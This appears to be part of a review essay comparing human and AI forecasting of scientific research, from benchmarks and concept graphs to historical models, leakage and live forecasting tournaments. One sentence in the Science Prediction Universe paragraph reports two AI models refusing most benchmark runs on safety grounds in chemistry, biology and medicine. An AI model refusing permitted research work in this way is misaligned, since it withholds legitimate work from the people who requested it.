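### Knowing which predictions to trust

A forecaster who is usually wrong can still be useful if it is clear when the forecasts are reliable. Scale AI asked experts and models to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right where they gave the lowest rating and about 80% where they gave the highest. Models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave.

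The 80% applies to a minority of questions. If experts averaged 20% overall and at least 5% in every group, the share of questions with the highest rating can't have been more than

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.20

Experts could reliably predict the answers to at most about one in five questions, but they could tell which ones. The models also did better on the questions that experts rated as predictable, and the experts' ratings were a better guide to a model's accuracy than the model's own ratings.

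On BrainBench, by contrast, both people and models were more often right when they were more confident. But Luo and colleagues calculated a model's confidence from the difference in perplexity between the two abstracts, whereas Scale AI asked the models to state theirs. Luo and colleagues suspect that asking in words gives less reliable judgments. If so, the models did poorly on SciPredict partly because of how they report confidence. Most users can't use perplexity instead, because commercial models usually don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it.

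Both tests measure whether a forecaster's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Neither measures calibration as CUSP does, because ratings out of 5 and differences in perplexity aren't probabilities and can't be used to calculate an expected calibration error. On CUSP's method-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones, which fits the SciPredict result. Wu and colleagues report scores but not confidence for the people in CUSP's human study.

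Combining people and models might work better than either alone. On BrainBench, people and models mostly found different abstracts difficult. The correlation between them was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. This seems at odds with SciPredict, where experts' ratings predicted how well models would do. The results may differ because SciPredict contains many outcomes that nobody could work out in advance, and experts can recognise those.

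### Why people win some tests and models win others

| Test | Task | Random guessing | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSP, yes/no | Judge whether a result will be achieved by a given month | 50% | 73.0% | 52.5% (GPT-4o) |
| CUSP, method choice | Pick the method from four options | 25% | 67.0% | 40.0% (GPT-4o) |
| SciPredict | Predict the outcome of a described experiment | Roughly 10–13% | About 20% | 14–26% |
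| BrainBench | Pick the real abstract from two versions | 50% | 63.4% | 81.4% (average of 15) |
| Wen and colleagues | Pick the more effective of two ideas | 50% | 48.9% | 64.4% (trained system) |

Models can do well on BrainBench and badly on CUSP's yes/no questions because the tasks differ. In BrainBench, one of two abstracts is real, and a model only has to judge which is more likely. A CUSP yes/no question also requires a sense of how fast the field is moving. Models tend to accept most claims or reject most claims, which badly lowers their yes/no scores but doesn't hurt them when they compare two versions.

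The two results from AI research are the hardest to reconcile. People scored 73.0% on CUSP's yes/no questions but 48.9% on pairs of ideas. Wen and colleagues chose a difficult set of pairs, which explains some of the gap, but hindsight probably explains more. Someone who lived through 2025 knows roughly what AI systems could do by the end of it, which helps in judging whether a benchmark score was within reach but not much in judging which of two unfamiliar methods works better. Wen and colleagues had to exclude only three of 225 answers because the person had read about both ideas.

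The studies also tested different kinds of models. CUSP compared people with off-the-shelf GPT-4o, while Wen and colleagues compared experts with a system trained for the task. Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored close to 50%, about the same as the experts. In BrainBench, Luo and colleagues read the models' probabilities directly, whereas GPT-4o answered CUSP's questions as a chatbot. Luo and colleagues also found that versions tuned for conversation did worse than the originals.

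These differences make it risky to say that people forecast research better than AI models, or the reverse. Of the four studies, people clearly did better only in CUSP's human study, which also gave them the greatest advantage from hindsight. Models did better when the task was to choose between two options, and in one of those cases the model had special training. When people and models had to predict the outcome of an unfamiliar experiment, they did about equally badly.

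Newer tests address some of these problems. *TasteVal* (2026) has models predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments from a description of each experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same project. It also compares the models with simple prediction rules, which CUSP's human study lacks. Always predicting the best score so far gives an average error of 0.561 on its scale, and always predicting the latest score gives 0.608, so a model needs an error below 0.561 to show any skill.

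*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) covers chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, and hides each experiment's outcome until the forecaster has committed to a prediction. It has 100 public tasks and 16 private ones, and tests much more recent models than CUSP does. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. As a result, only 28 tasks have scores for all 13 set-ups tested, while 94 have scores for all 11 set-ups that don't use those two models.

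## Forecasts from the publication record and from models trained on old texts

CUSP and the tests in the previous section cover single results. Some researchers instead forecast how a whole literature will develop, such as which topics scientists will combine next. Others train language models only on texts from before a date such as 1900 or 1930, which lets them test the models on many decades of later discoveries.

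### How a concept graph makes forecasts

A concept graph is a network built from papers. Each concept, such as "organic solar cell", is a node, and two concepts are linked if at least one abstract mentions both. The task is to predict which unlinked pairs will become linked within a few years.

As an invented example, suppose a 2012 paper mentions thin films, organic solar cells and molecular architecture, and a 2015 paper mentions thin films, tensile strain and crack growth. Each paper links its three concepts, so the graph has five nodes and six links. Four pairs are still unlinked, and a program gives each a probability of becoming linked by 2019:

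| Unlinked pair | Forecast | Linked by 2019? |
|---|---|---|
| Organic solar cell, tensile strain | 0.20 | No |
| Molecular architecture, tensile strain | 0.10 | Yes |
| Organic solar cell, crack growth | 0.05 | No |
| Molecular architecture, crack growth | 0.01 | No |

The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a pair that became linked had a higher forecast than a pair that didn't. Here the linked pair ranks above two of the other three, so the AUC is 2/3, or 0.67. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

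Early graphs of this kind covered biochemistry, with molecules as nodes, and then quantum physics. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) built a much larger one from 143,000 AI papers, with 64,719 concepts and nearly 18 million links. They compared ten methods, several of which were entries in a 2021 competition, for ranking 10 million unlinked pairs of concepts. The best AUC was about 0.93, and it was above 0.995 for pairs that later appeared together in at least three papers.

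Krenn and colleagues do not explain this near-certainty. Such pairs may mostly join terms that are already common and would soon have appeared together in a paper anyway. The best methods relied on hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours a concept has, which fits that explanation. The forecasts also benefited slightly from hindsight, because the list of concepts came from all the papers, including those from the years to be predicted.

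### New links in materials science

Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models*, applied the method to 221,000 abstracts. A language model picked out the concepts, and the finished graph had about 137,000. Their programs learned from links that formed between 2017 and 2019 and predicted those of 2020 to 2022. A program that used only network features reached an AUC of 0.911. The best program combined a more advanced analysis of the network with information about the concepts' meanings and reached 0.943.

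New links are so rare that almost all of the best program's predictions were wrong, even though that result sounds close to perfect. Only 307 of the 2 million pairs in the test became linked. The program predicted 165,467 links and got 253 of them right, which is 82% of the new links. One in 654 of its predictions was correct, about ten times the rate for pairs picked at random (one in about 6,500). Marwitz and colleagues chose to tolerate false alarms so as not to miss good ideas, and a shorter list of the program's top-ranked pairs would probably be right more often.

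Much of the accuracy also comes from a very simple pattern. Of the 307 new links, 290 joined concepts that already shared a neighbour, as all four pairs in the invented example do. A rule that ranked those pairs first and knew nothing else would put 94.5% of the new links in the top group and 56.7% of the other pairs in the bottom group. Its AUC would be

(0.945 + 0.567) / 2 = 0.76

The more surprising combinations are harder to predict. Seventeen links formed between concepts with no shared neighbour. The program that used only network features found one, and a program that used only the concepts' meanings found six.

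Marwitz and colleagues also showed ten materials scientists suggestions based on their own research. Of 292 suggestions, the scientists found 77 interesting, 107 already known or obvious, and 99 nonsensical or impossible to understand. One interesting suggestion was to combine tensile strain with molecular architecture by designing flexible molecules that keep a solar cell's layers from separating. The scientists sometimes changed their minds about a "nonsensical" combination after reading a paragraph on how it might work.

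A test built on a concept graph has one big advantage over CUSP because it includes the pairs of concepts that nobody combined. It therefore shows how rare successes are, and a program would get no credit for predicting that every pair will be combined. But a link shows only that an abstract mentioned both terms. A paper reporting that graphene oxide ruined a ceramic would count as much as one reporting that it improved the ceramic. CUSP's questions are about what a study achieved, which a concept graph can't predict.

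### PreScience: authors, sources, content and citations

PreScience uses more of the publication record. Ajith and colleagues collected 97,820 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, along with about 400,000 related papers, such as earlier work by the same authors. Programs can learn from the first year and are tested on the second. In four of the tasks, a program makes a prediction about a single future paper: its other authors given the first, the earlier papers it will mainly build on, what it will report, or how many citations it will get in its first 12 months.

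| Task | Score | Simple method | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-authors | Share of names right | 0.28 (most frequent past co-authors) | 0.34 |
| Main earlier papers | Share of papers right | 0.05 (papers the authors cite most) | 0.07 |
| Title and abstract | Similarity to the real ones, 1 to 10 | 4.31 (copy one of the earlier papers) | 5.86 |
| Citations | Rank correlation with the real counts | 0.37 (author and citation statistics only) | 0.53 |

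For the first two tasks, the program makes as many guesses as there are right answers, and its score is the share it gets right. For example, if four other people wrote the paper, the program names four people.

Co-authors are easier to predict than the earlier papers a team will build on, since people tend to keep working with the same colleagues. No system predicted those papers well, even when given the full team. GPT-5 with search tools scored best on that task, on a sample of 500 papers, but its lead over the simple method is within the margin of error.

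Writing the title and abstract is the task closest to CUSP's proposal questions, and it has a similar weakness. The model is given the real paper's main references, which can reveal a lot about the paper. One paper from September 2025 found a direction in a language model's internal activity that indicates when a question can't be answered from the text provided. Its references included a study of how models linearly represent true and false statements, and another on signs of unanswerable questions in a model's hidden states. GPT-5, with access to the earlier literature, proposed nearly the same idea and scored 9 out of 10. GPT-4o, given the same references, proposed a general system for handling faulty questions and scored 4.

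Newer versions of PreScience also include forecasts for whole topics. Ajith and colleagues divided AI research into 202 topics and tried to predict how each one's share of papers would change from the first year to the second. Extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15% of the variation in these changes. The best of their other rules, based on how widely cited a topic's authors were, explained 17%. They tried only simple rules, so a better method may exist, but one year of recent history isn't enough to predict the next year precisely.

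PreScience also had GPT-5 write a year's worth of imaginary papers, adding each to the literature that later ones could build on. The imaginary papers were less varied than the real ones from the same period. They also became increasingly similar to one another, while their distance from the original literature stayed about the same. CUSP would not detect this lack of variety because it grades each proposal separately, so a model could get decent scores by suggesting much the same thing for many problems. But PreScience covers only AI, and none of its tasks involves predicting whether or when a particular result will be achieved.

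### Matter-of-Fact: judging what is feasible

*Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) comes closer to CUSP's yes/no questions and has more reliable answers. A language model read 500 materials science papers in full and wrote pairs of claims, one true and one false or clearly infeasible. The 8,400 claims are about superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. The models being tested may use only literature published before the source paper.

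The best accuracy was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing, and came from Claude Sonnet 3.7 with 20 solved examples and no search. That model accepted 87% of the true claims and 44% of the false ones, a gap of 43 percentage points. On CUSP, the much newer GPT-5.4 accepted original claims only 3 percentage points more often than altered ones. The older model is unlikely to be that much better at judging science, so most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

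Unlike CUSP's altered claims, the false claims have no deadline, so their labels don't depend on what other teams had achieved by a certain month. Jansen and colleagues also gave the model the whole paper and told it to write claims that were wrong, not just unsupported. A materials scientist who checked 100 claims against their source papers agreed with 93 of the labels. After seeing the model's explanations, the scientist agreed with 99, but this second check was not independent.

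Accuracy with open search is another check on the labels. OpenAI's o4-mini got 90% of the Matter-of-Fact claims right when it could search papers from any date, and 96% when it had the source paper. GPT-5.4 with open search got only 59.9% of CUSP's yes/no questions right. The size of this gap supports the suspicion that some of CUSP's altered claims have doubtful answers, although the two tests used different models and search tools.

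Clearer labels may also make the questions easier. A model can reject a claim that contradicts basic physics without forecasting anything, and it may learn what invented claims tend to look like. The 20 solved examples raised o4-mini's score from 58% to 71%, which could partly reflect that kind of learning. Recall of the source papers seems less of a concern, since each of the three models' scores differed by no more than about one point between papers from before and after its cutoff.

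Even moderate accuracy could save a lot of work. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. With restricted search, o4-mini accepted 60% of the true claims and 18% of the false ones. At those rates, it would accept 6 true hypotheses and 178 false ones, so the laboratory would run 184 experiments instead of 1,000 and miss 4 discoveries. Real hypotheses may be harder to sort than these claims, so this estimate is optimistic.

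Matter-of-Fact can measure whether a model can identify what is physically possible, separately from whether it can judge how fast a field moves, while CUSP tests both together. But something can be feasible for decades before anyone does it, and only a test with dates, like CUSP, can show whether a model can predict when it will happen.

### Asking a model from 1900 for modern physics

A modern model can only be tested on what happened after its training cutoff, usually a year or two of research, while a model trained only on old books and newspapers could be tested on a century of discoveries. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a demanding test of this kind, in which a model trained on what people knew in 1911 would have to arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes another version, in which the training data stops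 before 1905 and the model has to arrive at special relativity. Hassabis said in May 2026 that current systems "clearly can't" pass.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar with a model called Machina Mirabilis. It has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text, according to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* (2026). Hla described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them.

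*Nature* reported on the results in 2026, and 张 (2026) summarized that report in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. According to the summary, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta that Einstein used to explain the effect in 1905. But the model didn't develop the idea further. Most of its answers failed because they imitated the language of old physics without connecting the phenomena.

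Even the near miss is hard to interpret, because the person who writes the prompt can give away part of the discovery. Hla knew which observations had mattered and chose them for the model, while a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many oddities deserved attention. The prompts for general relativity included Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator, an important step towards the theory. CUSP's questions also give away part of a discovery by stating the result.

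The failures don't show much about current AI either, because Hla's model is tiny. Leading models are far more capable, but they were all trained on texts that cover relativity, so open problems are a better test of whether they can find something new. In May 2026, for example, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been unresolved for 80 years. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called this real conceptual progress, while noting that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

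A larger historical model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) suggest testing it on later inventions such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but they give no results for these. They did measure how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model, using a metric closely related to the perplexity in BrainBench. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is only a rough measure of foresight, since a description can also be surprising because it contains words that didn't exist in 1930.

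They also gave models trained on pre-1931 text some examples of Python and asked for new programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, Talkie correctly wrote the decoding function. This only required changing a plus to a minus, and all the successes were about that simple. But the models' training text predates digital computers, so this is evidence that they can apply a familiar idea, in this case undoing an operation, in a new setting.

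### How later knowledge gets into old texts

Talkie's answers included facts from after the period its training texts were meant to cover. When asked about 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. It also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues explain that some documents are misdated, and that later editions of old books can contain modern introductions or footnotes. Software that transcribes scanned pages can also insert modern facts by mistake.

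In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced two such leaks to errors in library dating. Junchi Yu, who conceived CUSP, is a co-author. Their model, TypewriterLM, was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1913 or earlier, nearly all of it from Harvard's libraries, yet it could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The catalogue sometimes dates a journal or other series by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be listed as published before 1914.

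To see how common leaks are, the team asked several historical models about 1,744 events from 1700 to 2025. The share of later events that a model knew something about was tiny: 0.6% for the version of TypewriterLM that leaked most and 0.9% for talkie. These figures are less reassuring than they look, because the models also know little about the events they were supposed to read about. The same version of TypewriterLM knew something about only 20.3% of events before its cutoff. If it were equally likely to remember a leaked event, its training text would cover about 3% of the later ones:

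0.006 / 0.203 = 0.03

The true share could well be higher, since a leaked event probably appears in fewer texts and is harder to remember.

Training these models to answer questions is another source of leakage. Modern chatbots learn to do this from example conversations, which don't exist for 1900. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues found that GPT-1900, Hla's model of the same size and period, learned from answers written by modern language models. Levine's team used Claude to grade talkie's answers, and an earlier version of talkie started replying in the style of internet lists. Apart from common function words, TypewriterLM's training answers use only words from the historical passages they are based on, but a modern model still helped write the questions.

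A few leaked documents matter much more in tests of models trained on old texts than they do in CUSP. If a model was trained on 1% of the papers it is supposed to forecast, its average score over thousands of CUSP questions will hardly change. But a single misdated physics textbook could let a model appear to discover relativity. Anyone claiming such a discovery would have to search the training text for the theory and for later descriptions of it.

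If researchers can solve this problem, they could use historical models to test foresight over decades, while CUSP covers 27 months. They could also test whether a model can come up with a new theory without a question that describes the result. But these tests can't show how well today's leading models would do, because too little old text survives to train anything comparable. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022.

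## Forecasts made before the outcome was known

People and models make live forecasts before anyone knows the answer, so the models can't have read about the outcome. This rules out the leakage that affects both CUSP and the models trained on old texts. Live forecasts also avoid the selection effect that makes dates on CUSP look late. Whoever writes a live question doesn't know how it will end, so projects that stall or fail stay in the test. In the live tournament covered by Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, held in early 2026, 67% of the yes/no questions ended in "no", whereas all of CUSP's original claims came true.

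Even a little leakage matters when two forecasters are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions that had already closed. The score was 0.111 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The system's developers estimated that leakage affected 1.65% of its search results. If a leaked answer cuts the error on a question to zero, leaks on fewer than 3% of the questions would explain the whole lead:

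0.003 / 0.111 = 0.027

The developers also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show a difference in performance between the system and the prediction markets it was compared with.

### CUSP's Time Capsule

Wu and colleagues wrote a set of live questions, the Time Capsule, about events after April 2026. One is what the highest reported temperature for superconductivity will be by the end of 2027, and another is whether an AI model that isn't a transformer will lead the MMLU-Pro rankings by December 2028. All six models forecast higher global carbon dioxide emissions in 2027 than in 2025. The question about the first drug "designed primarily by artificial intelligence" to win US approval has no closing date, so it could stay open for years, and people may disagree about what "primarily" means.

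Wu and colleagues use the Time Capsule to compare the models' expectations, and it doesn't count towards a model's accuracy on CUSP. Some of its questions can now be answered. The models forecast the record score on Humanity's Last Exam at three later dates. In April 2026 the record was 56.8% without tools such as web search and 64.7% with them.

| Model | Without tools, October 2026 | With tools, October 2026 | With tools, April 2027 | With tools, October 2027 |
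|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 78% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 71% | 72% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 69.5% | 72% | 78% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 62% | 71% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 75% | 73% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 72% | 78% |

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The announcement came nine days after the end of October, so it only approximately tests the October forecasts. Five of the six forecasts were below 74.2%, GPT-5.4's by 0.2 points and GPT-4o's by 6.2. On average the models expected a gain of 6.7 points, and the actual gain was at least 9.5.

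Some of the forecasts for 2027 are already too low. The record of 74.2% can't go down, and it is higher than what four of the models expected for April 2027 and what Claude Sonnet 4.5 expected for October 2027.

Still, the models did better than some simple rules. Predicting no change would have missed by 9.5 points, and extending the recent trend might have missed by more. The record without tools had risen from 21.6% in June 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026, or about 3.5 points a month. At that pace, a score of 64.7% would have reached 86% by October. All six models forecast slower progress, and progress with tools apparently did slow. Anthropic's figure doesn't show whether the forecasts for the record without tools were right.

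Some of the forecasts can be ruled out before the outcome is known, because a record cannot fall. DeepSeek R1 forecast that the record without tools would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later. GPT-OSS-20B forecast that the record with tools would drop from 75% to 73%. These errors suggest that the two models forecast each date separately.

Agreement between the models is weak evidence that their forecasts are well informed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaMA 3.3 gave identical forecasts for October, both with and without tools, although their training data ends 13 months apart. Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025, after the cutoffs of four of the six models. Those four had little information beyond the description and the current record, and may just have added a modest amount to that record.

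The forecasts for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are even less useful for judging which model forecasts better. The record was 94.6% in April, and the forecasts for October ranged from 95.2% (GPT-4o) to 96.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.5), a difference of less than three questions.

### A record that fell within a month

Another Time Capsule question is when an AI system will reach 83% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. The record was 79.6% in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the six models had forecast.

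This fits the pattern of late forecasts on CUSP, but it is only one question, and the record came so soon that a forecast could hardly have been too early. Even a forecast of two months would have been too late.

Scoring the Time Capsule now also brings back some of the selection bias that live questions are supposed to avoid. A question about when something will happen closes quickly only if progress is fast, so the questions on which the models were too optimistic are still open. A fair score for dates has to wait until most of the questions have closed or count the open ones too. Questions with a fixed closing date, such as the October scores, don't have this problem.

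### The 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics

One Time Capsule question is what the 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics will reward. The prize went to Francis Halzen for decisive contributions to the IceCube Neutrino Observatory and the discovery of high-energy neutrinos from beyond the solar system, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026). Wu and colleagues print the question but not the six models' answers, so readers cannot score the answers from the paper.

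Other AI forecasts made before the announcement are public. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) compares forecasts from several AI systems with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. Each forecaster gave probabilities for named candidates, and its score was the sum of the squared errors, so lower is better. A forecaster that names nobody scores 1, because its only error is giving the winner a probability of 0.

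No forecaster beat 1. A system called Branchus was the only one to name Halzen at all, and it did so in just one of three runs. Beating 1 doesn't require picking the winner as the favourite. A forecaster who gave ten candidates 10% each, with Halzen among them, would have scored

0.9² + 9 × 0.1² = 0.90

By contrast, a forecaster who gave two losing favourites 30% each would have scored 1.18. The forecasters gave too much probability to the wrong names, and the betting market did no better than the AI systems.

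This is weak evidence about forecasting discoveries, however, because the IceCube discovery was already more than a decade old and the hard part was guessing which of many known achievements a committee would choose.

### ForecastBench: AI against superforecasters

The largest live comparisons between AI and people concern general events. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, collects probability forecasts on two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. Dataset questions come from templates that use regularly updated figures, such as share prices or economic statistics. New systems join the main ranking 50 days after they submit their forecasts, once enough outcomes are known.

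In April 2026, superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on these questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Seventeen submissions also ranked above superforecasters in preliminary results for dataset questions.

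Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Its overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the superforecasters (p = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind did not differ significantly from them either, but the case for calling those systems equal to superforecasters is weaker, with p-values of about 0.15.

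The Forecasting Research Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts, which were made on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares steadily improving AI systems with a human score that stays fixed. The institute acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

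The market questions have another weakness, which matters more for science. Forecasters see the current market price with each question, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters' scores with those prices in August 2026. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested, 442 did worse than the market price. None clearly beat it after correcting for the number of comparisons, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Parity on these questions may therefore partly reflect both sides staying close to the market's already good forecast. Few research projects have a market price to copy, and CUSP's questions don't supply one.

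### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus offers a more direct comparison, because people and AI systems forecast the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half. Neither team could see the other's forecasts.

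For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the bot team's score on each one is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 50%, the bots score −18. Zero means that the two teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
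| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). A score of −0.26 is like giving 59.8% to something the professionals gave 60%, and a gap that small could easily be luck. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help; a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

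The AI win in the Metaculus Cup in September supports the same conclusion. The best AI systems are now about as good as the best people at forecasting general events. These comparisons are free of the hindsight that may have helped people in CUSP's human study.

Some of the models in CUSP contributed to these results. Metaculus ran 65 bots with the same basic prompt, and the second-best of these used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some outside developers answered a survey, and of the ten respondents with the highest-ranked bots, nine used GPT-5.4 for at least part of their final forecast. Both models score close to 50% on CUSP's yes/no questions.

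Part of the difference is that the bots could read current news and gave probabilities instead of a plain yes or no.

Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That advice helps when two thirds of yes/no questions end in "no", but it produces wrong answers on CUSP's original claims, where something new always happened. The same model can therefore look skilled in a live tournament and too pessimistic on CUSP.

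### How few of the questions concern science

Natural sciences is one of the 17 categories that Metaculus lists for its spring tournament, so an even spread would have put about six of the 99 shared questions in it. The published examples include Tesla's deliveries, the price of petrol and whether OpenAI would file to go public. The example closest to science is how March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, which can be answered with the next measurement in a long series, without any new discovery.

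ForecastBench is even further from CUSP. Its dataset questions draw on records of armed conflict, economic and financial statistics, and Wikipedia. Its market questions can be about anything people want to bet on, but bettors need an outcome they can check easily and preferably soon, so few are likely to bet on whether some new material will block interference at a thickness of 1 micrometre.

The spring tournament also covered a shorter period. All its questions closed within about five months, while the date questions on CUSP can require forecasts more than two years ahead. Skill at reading the news helps less over the longer period.

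Evidence also suggests that skill on ordinary questions doesn't carry over fully to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The test took place about a year before the essay appeared, so newer systems may have improved.

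### Whether people are late too

People have also expected some AI advances much too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42, as noted in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026).

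Events with a probability of 8.6% do sometimes happen, so one surprise is weak evidence that the forecasts were poor. But both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH and MMLU, two widely used tests. The institute set these questions in advance, so selecting only successful advances can't explain the errors. Human forecasters, like AI models, have therefore predicted that advances in AI would come later than they did.

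This pattern may not hold across all of science and technology. In the same tournament, participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Those forecasts concerned costs and deployment more than discoveries, but they show that people don't always predict dates that are too late. The late dates in CUSP for chemistry or biology could still reflect a weakness of the models, and a fair check would need chemists and biologists to date the same results in advance.

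Forecasters have been cautious about AI's ability to forecast. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, doubted in 2025 that language models were the right tool for forecasting, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) he considers them close to human performance. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027, and the bots were nearly level within months. The projection hasn't quite failed, because the bots haven't clearly overtaken the professionals and the team that drew level combined ten specialised systems.

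Well-known public predictions, by contrast, have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger, an anonymous site, had graded five of them by August 2026, and only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed include claims that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

This is weak evidence that people expect AI advances too early, because the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. Also, a claim that something will happen by 2025 can be wrong only by being too early, which is the reverse of the selection effect on CUSP.

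## What the results mean for choosing research

Wu and colleagues expect the errors that models make on CUSP to matter when scientists and funders use AI to decide what to work on. They describe four risks:

- An overconfident model may rank competing projects in the wrong order.
- A model that habitually answers yes or no may bias go/no-go decisions on speculative ideas.
- A model that expects advances too late may delay investment in fast-moving fields.
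- A model that proposes plausible methods may lead researchers to pursue approaches that never work out.

These are inferences from test scores. CUSP did not observe anyone choosing a project, with or without AI.

The evidence most strongly supports the concern that models could mislead go/no-go decisions. A team that asked LLaMA 3.3 whether a result was achievable would nearly always get a yes, while a team that asked GPT-OSS-20B would usually get a no. The evidence that forecasts would lead teams to invest too late is weaker, because CUSP's selection of events makes even good forecasts look late. Overconfidence alone doesn't spoil a ranking of projects, since a model that overstated every project's chances by 20 percentage points would still put them in the right order. A method that differs from the published one may also work just as well.

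### More ideas than anyone can test

Choosing research well matters more when scientists have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *AI in Science* on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Using AI saved the scientists nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

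Experiments haven't sped up as much. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may include too many frequent AI users. James Zou, one of CUSP's senior authors, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry.

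Scientists already ask AI for help choosing what to research. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked AI what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied their own idea and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

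Funders face a similar surplus of applications, which rose by an average of 57% across 12 funders between 2022 and 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). AI makes applications easier to write, but *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) also points to tighter budgets, which put more pressure on researchers to win particular grants.

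### What scientists thought of AI's ideas

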